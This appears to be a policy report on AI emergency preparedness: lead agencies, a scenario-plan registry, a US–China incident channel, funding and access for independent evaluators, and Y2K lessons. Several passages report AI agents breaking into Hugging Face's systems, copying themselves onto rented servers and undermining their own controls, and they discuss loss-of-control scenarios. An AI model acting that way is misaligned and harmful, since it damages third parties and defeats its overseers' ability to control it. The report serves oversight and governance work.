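An outside auditor might have caught the warnings that got lost inside OpenAI in May and June, but the accord is about how developers govern themselves and should not be counted as a response plan. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, which matters in an emergency because they run two of the largest cloud services and might have to suspend the machines that an escaped agent was using.

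### Who would take charge?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can trace the incident to its source, contain it and repair the damage. We can check this by asking whether a government has named someone to lead the response, given them legal power, and made them practise.

In the United States, the agency leading the response has varied by incident. Amazon took the Fable 5 jailbreak to the White House, and Commerce issued the order. Hugging Face called the FBI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to add AI incidents to existing response procedures, and NIST presents the October practices as progress on this. On 4 October, Gizmodo reported, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force could become the missing lead agency, but the appointment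 doesn't settle who would call the cloud companies in an emergency.

The British government has a better system for testing its general readiness. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a National Capabilities Assessment of all 23 of the state's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for flaws in the results. But Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across departments.

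Britain's risk register also tends to miss this kind of danger. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials judge rarer than once in 100,000 years, and it treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. Britain's planning has had gaps like this before. An influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people who spread a disease without symptoms, as many did with COVID-19.

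China has the most complete arrangement on paper. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for companies, updated that September, define ten incident categories and four severity levels, and follow the stages of the country's general emergency law: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

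Emergency powers are less of a problem than leadership. American governors have broad emergency powers, and Commerce showed with its June order that it can take a model off the market within hours. British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model, though the hospitals and police forces that would deal with the consequences answer to 27 national governments. But a recall works only if the company still controls its model. In the earlier example, after the agent was off, Alder's customers still needed someone to find and suspend forty rented servers.

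Practice seems to be the weakest part. CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, before agents could do what OpenAI's did. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found particularly clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents, and cross-border exercises. Governments may run exercises they don't publicise, so the true position could be a little better, but those exercises don't help companies that don't know about them.

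### A registry of emergency plans

Mengesha's answer to this is a Scenario Response Registry, in which each party writes down beforehand what it would do. The idea is that a crisis shouldn't be the first time a cloud company learns what a developer expects from it. It would work like this:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, such as an agent that copies itself onto rented servers.
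2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if–then" plan. It states what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The public authority that runs the registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. Drills and real incidents show what the scenarios missed, and the panel revises them.

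In the case of Alder's scripts, Alder might state in its plan that it will cut off the agent within an hour. The cloud company might state in its own plan that it will search for suspicious scripts once the developer sends a description of them. Comparing the two plans in the registry would show that Alder's doesn't mention sending a description. Adding that step would take almost no effort and could save the hospitals a day.

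Mengesha would let many people see the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. That seems necessary, since attackers would find the plans useful, and sharing a plan to delay a product with competitors could raise antitrust concerns.

A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Companies with weaker plans would face more audits. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if a trigger it had set occurred and it failed to act.

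A bond on its own rewards companies for making vague commitments, because it is harder to prove that they broke them. Suppose shutting down the agent would cost Alder $40 million in sales, and there is a 50% chance that outsiders could prove that Alder had reached its trigger and done nothing. An $80 million bond would make ignoring the plan as expensive, on average, as following it, and a larger bond would give Alder a reason to act. If Alder had promised only to "take appropriate action if risks become unacceptable", the chance of proving a breach might fall to 5%, and the bond would have to exceed $800 million to have the same effect.

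Mengesha's scheme partly addresses this by scoring the quality of plans. One way to make the score hard to game would be to give two reviewers the same facts and ask each whether the plan's trigger had occurred. If they often disagreed, the company would have to rewrite the plan.

A company could also describe a response team that exists only in the document, which Mengesha calls performative compliance. He hopes that standardised, dated plans will discourage empty promises. The poker-chip experiments give some reason to doubt that this is enough, since most players broke their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. Unannounced drills would be a better check; for example, the authority could call the number in the plan on a Saturday to test whether the team responds.

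Mengesha acknowledges that the panel may also choose the wrong scenarios, that companies or officials may capture it, and that people may mistake a filed plan for real preparation. He still thinks it is better to start an imperfect registry now than to wait for a perfect one. The smallest useful version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. It could be a pilot with two developers, one cloud company and one agency, and it is hard to see a good argument against trying it.

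### Which abilities to build first

Governments can't prepare for everything, so in the summer of 2026 Mengesha and four colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce tried out a way to choose what to prepare for. They looked for abilities that would be useful in many different crises, and avoided ranking scenarios by probability because experts disagree so widely about AI's future.

The full library has 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each kind, the scenarios vary by three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Considering all eight combinations of these features forces the planner to examine cases that wouldn't otherwise come to mind.

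The team also listed 65 things a government might need to do, each a verb with an object, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each pair of ability and scenario, a rater answers up to five questions:

- Does the ability apply to this scenario?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Is it necessary, in the sense that nothing could replace it?
- How much would it help, from 1 (hardly at all) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
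- How bad are its side effects, from 1 to 3?

The planner then picks a rule and counts the scenarios in which each ability passes. The table applies four of the team's rules to two abilities in one scenario, using invented scores. Both abilities are necessary. "Mobilise agencies" scores 2 for help and 1 for side effects, and "Cut off the servers" scores 3 for help and 2 for side effects.

| Rule | An ability passes if it... | Mobilise agencies | Cut off the servers |
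|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | helps (2 or 3) without severe side effects | Yes | Yes |
| Decisive-only | changes the crisis (3) without severe side effects | No | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | helps, with minimal side effects (1) | Yes | No |
| Load-bearing | helps, and nothing can replace it | Yes | Yes |

A fifth rule, for the worst cases, applies the load-bearing test only to the seven scenarios that threaten human survival.

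Coordination would help in most crises but would rarely end one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules, but not under the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios (about one of 28), while containing a deployed system passed in 32% (about nine).

This makes the result a little less surprising than it sounds. Calling the right people together seldom hurts anyone, so coordination will do well under any rule that penalises side effects. Coordination is a sensible first investment because it is inexpensive and widely useful, but it doesn't follow that a government that has invested in it can neglect the means to shut down servers.

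The team also judged that 12 of the 13 abilities it rated would generally need advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. Biological and cyber crises looked easier to manage because existing institutions could handle part of the response.

All these numbers are weak evidence, as Mengesha and colleagues admit. They rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, nobody rated any of them more than twice, and the raters were the researchers themselves. A different team might choose other scenarios and get another ranking. The pilot does show that a small group can do this kind of planning in a few months. It recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which companies, suppliers and foreign regulators that institution already knows. Both steps are easy enough to be worth taking even on weak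 evidence.

### The US–China channel

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that the United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China–U.S. AI Dialogue".

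The Chinese and American governments' existing documents use the word "incident" differently. If criminals used an AI system to attack a bank, China's guidelines would count this as an AI security incident, but the American practices would not count it as a control incident, because the agent was following instructions. This difference matters a great deal because officials could spend the first hours of an emergency discussing whether the US–China channel covers it.

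The channel also needs rules about who may use it, how soon they must call and what they should send. A useful call might describe the signs of an attack and name the servers involved, but it would not need to explain how the model works. This matters because each government suspects the other of wanting its technology. In June, the Commerce Department blocked two models partly for fear of Chinese military intelligence, and it would be unlikely to welcome a channel that required it to describe an American model's most dangerous abilities to Beijing.

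The strongest argument for the channel is that it could prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's test agents broke into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American servers and reasonably suspect the US government. Hugging Face didn't know for days whose agents it was dealing with, and it wasn't considering retaliation, as the Chinese government might be. An early message that a private company's test had gone wrong, with evidence that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent a crisis much worse than the break-in.

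Earlier hotlines give reason for caution. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing with authority to talk. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. But after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

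The telephone link was working in 2023, but Beijing treated answering as a political favour and withheld it when relations were bad, which is when a hotline is most needed. An AI channel between political leaders would probably have the same weakness.

The US–China channel might work better if engineers ran it. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, helped write the country's AI safety framework and would be a natural counterpart for CISA. The two could exchange test messages every week, so that a missed reply would be noticed. They could also agree that either side may send a written warning without waiting for an answer. If the warning included the addresses of the attacking servers, the other side could block them even if its government officials were unwilling to talk.

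## Who pays independent evaluators and watchdogs

The public learned most of what it knows about the AI incidents of 2026 from the companies involved. Outsiders need money and access to check those accounts, and the companies control some of the money and most of the access.

### What outsiders contribute

Non-profits, academics and campaigners, often grouped as civil society, can investigate incidents they neither caused nor have to fix. They also keep records such as the AI Incident Database, which has collected public reports of AI failures since 2020. A hospital or a journalist can use it to check whether a similar failure has happened before.

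Independent evaluators can also warn people in terms that a company would avoid. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and thought it might be the last one. This was her personal view, and it went further than the official report she had worked on.

Employees have also raised concerns, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* and by resigning. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Dario Amodei's September essay came after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about existential threats. But employees who talk to outsiders may risk their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for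 how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that's true, evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever their contracts allow.

### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are losing control of their AI agents, investigated the intrusion with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. The two groups reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed its role. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

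| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who invited them | OpenAI |
| Who did the work | Two METR employees and one from Redwood, on contract to METR |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits |
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Review | OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't public |
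| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The scope excluded some of the most important questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated the incident, and how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. The message boards that OpenAI's staff had seen in May were also outside the agreed dates. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did in July, but not why the company had failed to act on earlier warnings.

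Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had published the day before the agreement. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer is worth knowing, but it could also take some of the blame off OpenAI.

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned for a two-day visit and about 285 transcripts. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set of transcripts. It also switched off the security filters on the model they were using for analysis, which had hindered their work much as they had at Hugging Face.

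The investigators still had less access than METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to run every model involved. The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

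OpenAI's power to review the text also affected the public report. The investigators' private report to the company contained over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. In return, METR could describe the terms publicly and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important, except where the report noted it.

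METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission is good evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure without receiving a fee, since METR had no reason to invent the worry.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States. The board doesn't need an airline's invitation, and the airline can't choose the board's questions.

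### Where the money comes from

METR does not take money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It does accept free use of models for both research and assessments. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier, looser rule, under which METR would take donations from developers' staff as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half its funding.

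In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

Other groups have different policies on taking money from companies. The research group Epoch AI gets general support from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker. Epoch AI's *Support us* also lists paid work for companies, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has refused corporate money since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute — funding-policy*. It can do without that money partly because it doesn't need access to a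 company's unreleased models to criticise its market power.

Companies also give money through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in October 2023 with contributions from its four founders and several philanthropists. The Fund chose a group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to an announcement reproduced on Longterm Wiki. The recipients included universities and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. SecureBio is now also one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, so it depends for access on a company that helped create one of its funders. Pooling the money at least makes it harder for one company to punish a grantee.

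| Source | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Commitments to METR | About $71 million in six months |
| Pooled company grants | AI Safety Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum | More than $10 million allocated for research |
| Corporate foundation | OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion promised in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience" together |
| Direct company spending | Anthropic and Accenture, on capacity for evaluation | At least $1 billion each over five years |
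| Government | The AI Office's contract with METR | A small part of METR's income |
| Free model use | The Hugging Face inquiry | About $400,000 |

These figures cover different periods and purposes, so they can't be added into a total for the field. Little of the OpenAI Foundation's money may reach watchdogs. But if Anthropic and Accenture keep to their plan, each will spend an average of $200 million a year, and company-funded evaluation could soon be much larger than donor-funded evaluation.

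Philanthropic money can also come from people who have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Moskovitz's fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work. None of this shows that they influence anyone's findings, but a rule against money from AI companies and their staff doesn't exclude the companies' shareholders.

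The purpose of the money also matters. If a developer pays for a single assessment, the evaluator's next contract may depend on how much the developer liked the result. General support pays the same salaries whatever the evaluator finds, so a donor who dislikes one report has a slower and less targeted way to respond. But a group that depends on general support from a single donor could still close if that donor lost interest, and its staff will know which topics the donor cares about.

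### How money and access affect findings

In AI, the best evidence comes from evaluators' own admissions. Under its confidentiality agreements, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against calling those projects audits.

Conditions have improved since then, but METR still makes concessions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it was slow to contest redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also offered a "silent exit option", presumably a way for a company to withdraw without publicity. These concessions may have been a sensible way to get four competitors into one study, but a regulator deciding where to send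 its inspectors would want to compare the companies.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that companies' terms of service made some uninvited researchers afraid of losing their accounts or facing legal action for testing models in good faith. Company programmes that grant access to selected researchers were a poor substitute because they were not independent of corporate incentives. The paper proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research.

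Funders can also require evaluators to keep the funding secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test models, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI launched its o3 model in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch later said that it should have negotiated harder for openness. This doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the problems, but people reading o3's score on the test had a right to know about OpenAI's funding and access.

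Medicine has much better data on how funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined comparisons of drug and device studies that manufacturers had sponsored with studies they had not. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported favourable results, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to do so.

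The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, so an AI company can't rule out that its funding influenced an evaluator's findings just by showing that the evaluator used sound methods. Part of the gap in results may have an innocent cause, such as companies paying for trials of drugs that already look promising. But a sponsor can also skew the findings by comparing its drug with a weak competitor or choosing which results to publish.

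*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that comes closer to the problem of paying evaluators. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

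Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The new system changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the repeat checks. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a company is controlling its AI agents. Even so, this is stronger evidence than the medical studies, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system.

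### The case for taking the companies' help

Refusing all help from developers would make evaluators more independent but much less useful, because only a developer can give outsiders access to a model it hasn't released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, sells such work and would benefit from wider access, but its argument fits the facts, since the main model in the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

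Funding affects how quickly a watchdog can investigate. The investigators had to read a thousand very long transcripts within days and used AI agents to do it, which cost about $400,000 in model use. METR could now afford that, but a small university group probably couldn't. Without enough funding, an independent watchdog might publish its report a year late.

But this is an argument for access more than for fees. METR got access to OpenAI without being paid, and the law can force a company to hand over documents it would never volunteer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawsuits are far too slow for an emergency, though. It would be better to agree on evaluators' access beforehand and find their money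 elsewhere.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei promised in his September essay to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Both companies had started doing so by the end of November.

| Evaluator | Developer | Assignment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and practices | METR decides; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
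| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests models and their safeguards | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, for four months, look for models undermining their own controls | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and tests its monitoring | Public reporting planned |
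| Transluce | OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, for six weeks | Will report to OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

The companies chose all of these evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

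Accenture is the hardest choice to defend. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture does know how large companies use AI, which many non-profits don't. But if it reported that Claude was unsafe for business use, it would be criticising a product it helps to sell. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding this work.

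The main dispute was over publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Both companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, before Reuters published its article, so the evaluators' own bargaining may have done more than the press to change it.

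METR's final terms at Anthropic are good. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic cannot veto findings, and that METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted text. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need permission to publish. Anthropic describes this as a stage in getting to know a new partner.

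UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR's researchers may work under similar conditions, but their authority is quite different. Bank inspectors work for an agency that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't choose or remove them. METR is an independent organisation, and its researchers are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

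OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo has access only to agreed claims, models and time periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alert, but OpenAI won't confirm this and no document shows it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions.

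OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or remove information merely because it is unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential condition. Without that explanation, readers can mistake a narrow inquiry for a finding that nothing is wrong. The explanation may still only tell them that information is missing, not what it is.

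In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right that they differ, because an ordinary employee can speak to colleagues the company hasn't selected. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. These are pilots, so OpenAI may widen the access later, but it isn't obliged to.

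It is also unclear whether an embedded evaluator may go straight to the authorities. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can report incidents, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on "responsible disclosure periods". A waiting period makes sense for a report on training methods, but any wait would have been too long if an evaluator had seen OpenAI's agents entering Hugging Face on a Saturday. Each contract should state that an evaluator who sees serious harm under way may immediately call the victim and a named public authority without asking the developer first.

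### Separating payment from choice

Developers could still pay for most of this work without choosing who does it, for example through a pooled levy. If five developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year. Alder, with revenue of $20 billion, would pay $20 million whatever its last assessment found. An independent board would decide which evaluators to fund. A levy can also pay for work that no single developer would commission, such as comparing developers' safeguards or keeping a team on call at weekends. The board is the weak point, because companies that pay the levy will want seats on it.

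Governments could pay instead, which would remove the commercial funder. A public body may also be able to compel access. But budgets can shrink when attention moves elsewhere, and governments have their own interests. In the dispute over Fable 5, an evaluator funded by the Commerce Department would have had to judge a decision by the Commerce Secretary. Public money would suit incident records and basic research, since these are useful to everyone and need steady support.

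Under a third system, a regulator would assign evaluators from an approved list and set the fee that the developer must pay. This system is closest to the Gujarat experiment, and the developer that needs the most scrutiny would pay most of the cost. A fee that is too low would encourage superficial work, so the regulator would also have to repeat some of the tests.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified evaluators, and at present the same few keep appearing. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave even fewer people to assign and nobody well placed to notice the same problem at two companies.

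It seems best to combine a levy that trains evaluators and keeps some on call with assigned assessments at fixed fees once there are enough evaluators. The levy needs a law to be fully reliable, but developers could start a voluntary version by paying several years' money in advance into a fund they don't control. The AI Safety Fund already pools company money, so it would mainly need a board independent of the companies and a much larger budget. Until then, METR's rule of accepting access but not fees is probably the best an evaluator can do, though it works only for groups that can find donors.

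## The year 2000 computer problem

Companies and governments have faced a shared technical danger before. In the late 1990s they spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers before 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong on the day. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that serious.

The fault, known as Y2K, arose because programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so 1930 became 30. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1930 would subtract 30 from 00 and get −30 instead of 70.

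The fault affected banks, power companies, hospitals and governments. Most people who relied on these programs couldn't see it, but engineers could reveal it by setting a clock forward. The post *Y2K* quotes examples from Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led repair teams. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the reactor shut down. AI developers can't test a model this way before it exists.

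Everyone also knew the deadline, and nobody could move it. This probably helped people cooperate, as groups in the poker-chip experiments cooperated well when they knew exactly where the danger began.

### Who brought people together

President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, as chair. Koskinen describes the work in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). Each agency could send anyone to the council who could make decisions on the spot.

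The council identified 25 areas outside the federal government, from electricity to water treatment, where failures would do serious damage. In each area it paired a federal agency with the industry's trade associations. The Energy Department, for example, worked with the body that oversees the reliability of North America's electricity grid.

Many associations objected that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but had never run operations. They were still a good choice because companies already knew them and there was no time to build anything else. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concludes that top-down regulation wasn't practical on such a short schedule, except in industries that were already heavily regulated.

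Koskinen also relied on embarrassment. He invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, expecting that governors without one would quickly appoint one.

The international effort started later, in December 1998, when the United Nations and the World Bank brought together officials from about 120 countries. Koskinen later told Congress that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to a second meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all had a serious national programme. According to the United Nations' *Second Global Meeting of National Y2K Coordinators Begins at Headquarters* (1999), the coordinators discussed their countries' readiness in a closed session so they could be frank.

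Between the two meetings, the World Bank funded the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a small office in Washington. *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* (Wolf, 1999) put its budget at $1 million. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) says it was never formally part of the UN or the World Bank. Their backing gave it access to governments, and its informal status let it avoid their slow procedures. It sent bulletins to more than 400 people about every ten days and set up regional conferences, but left the repairs to others. Rich countries gave poorer ones more than $100 million for Y2K projects, and the World Bank lent another $169 million.

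Bosch (2017) points out in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation on Information Infrastructure* that this cooperation continued even during the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir. No government had anything to gain from another country's computers failing, whereas governments that compete over AI may see an advantage in a rival's trouble.

### How a status report travelled

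For the date change itself, the US government built a $50 million monitoring centre near the White House. Route Fifty's *Center will monitor global Y2K status* (1999) describes its procedures. Suppose a power company in Ohio had lost part of its network at midnight. Its report would have travelled roughly like this:

1. The company fills in a standard form, which asks whether its operations are normal or have minor or major problems. Its trade association may collect the forms for the whole industry.
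2. Specialists at the centre's energy desk analyse the report. If the failure is significant, they change the sector's status from green to yellow or red.
3. Koskinen and the centre's director compare it with reports from other sectors, then brief federal decision-makers and the public.
4. The US coordinator reports the country's status to the Cooperation Center, whose website shows a colour for each country and service.

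The monitoring centre couldn't order repairs, but many senior officials worked there over the New Year and could have acted quickly. In telecommunications, a team had a more direct role in repairs. The National Communications System's *National Security and Emergency Preparedness Telecom News* (2000) describes how it tracked faults, alerted the government and coordinated repairs with the telephone companies.

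New Zealand reached the year 2000 eighteen hours before Washington, which gave countries in later time zones some warning of failures. In 1996, a leap-year error had shut down computers at a New Zealand aluminium smelter, and an identical plant in Australia failed in the same way two hours later. A phone call might have prevented the second failure. By the end of 1999, the national coordinators had each other's contact details and a shared form for passing on such warnings.

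The system's weakness was that countries decided what to report. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some. Japan was much stricter and required institutions in even its most remote regions to report any glitch that might be related to Y2K, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2000).

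### The 1998 Act

Soon after Koskinen started, representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries told him that company lawyers were blocking the exchange of information. The lawyers worried about antitrust law, and about lawsuits if the information turned out to be wrong. Koskinen told the U.S. Congress that if it could do only one thing about Y2K, it should remove these risks. In response, Congress passed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which Clinton signed that October.

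| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken statements | In most cases, nobody could win damages over a false statement about Y2K without strong evidence that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless | Excluded statements in securities filings and in sales offers to consumers |
| Use in court | Someone suing a company generally couldn't use its labelled "readiness disclosure" to prove that the contents were true | A judge could make an exception for bad faith or fraud |
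| Antitrust | Competitors could share information and make agreements solely to prevent or fix Y2K failures | No boycotts, dividing up markets, or fixing prices or output |
| Answers to special government requests | The answers stayed confidential, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit | Agencies could still get the same facts by using other legal powers |

The Act protected companies for honest statements, but not for failing to make repairs. Customers could still sue over software that stopped working, and regulators kept their powers. This seems a good way to design a safe harbour, because a company gained nothing from the Act by leaving a fault in place.

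The protection covered statements and agreements made up to 14 July 2001. Congress could easily choose an expiry date because the problem would end, unlike the dangers covered by the proposed antitrust carve-out for AI.

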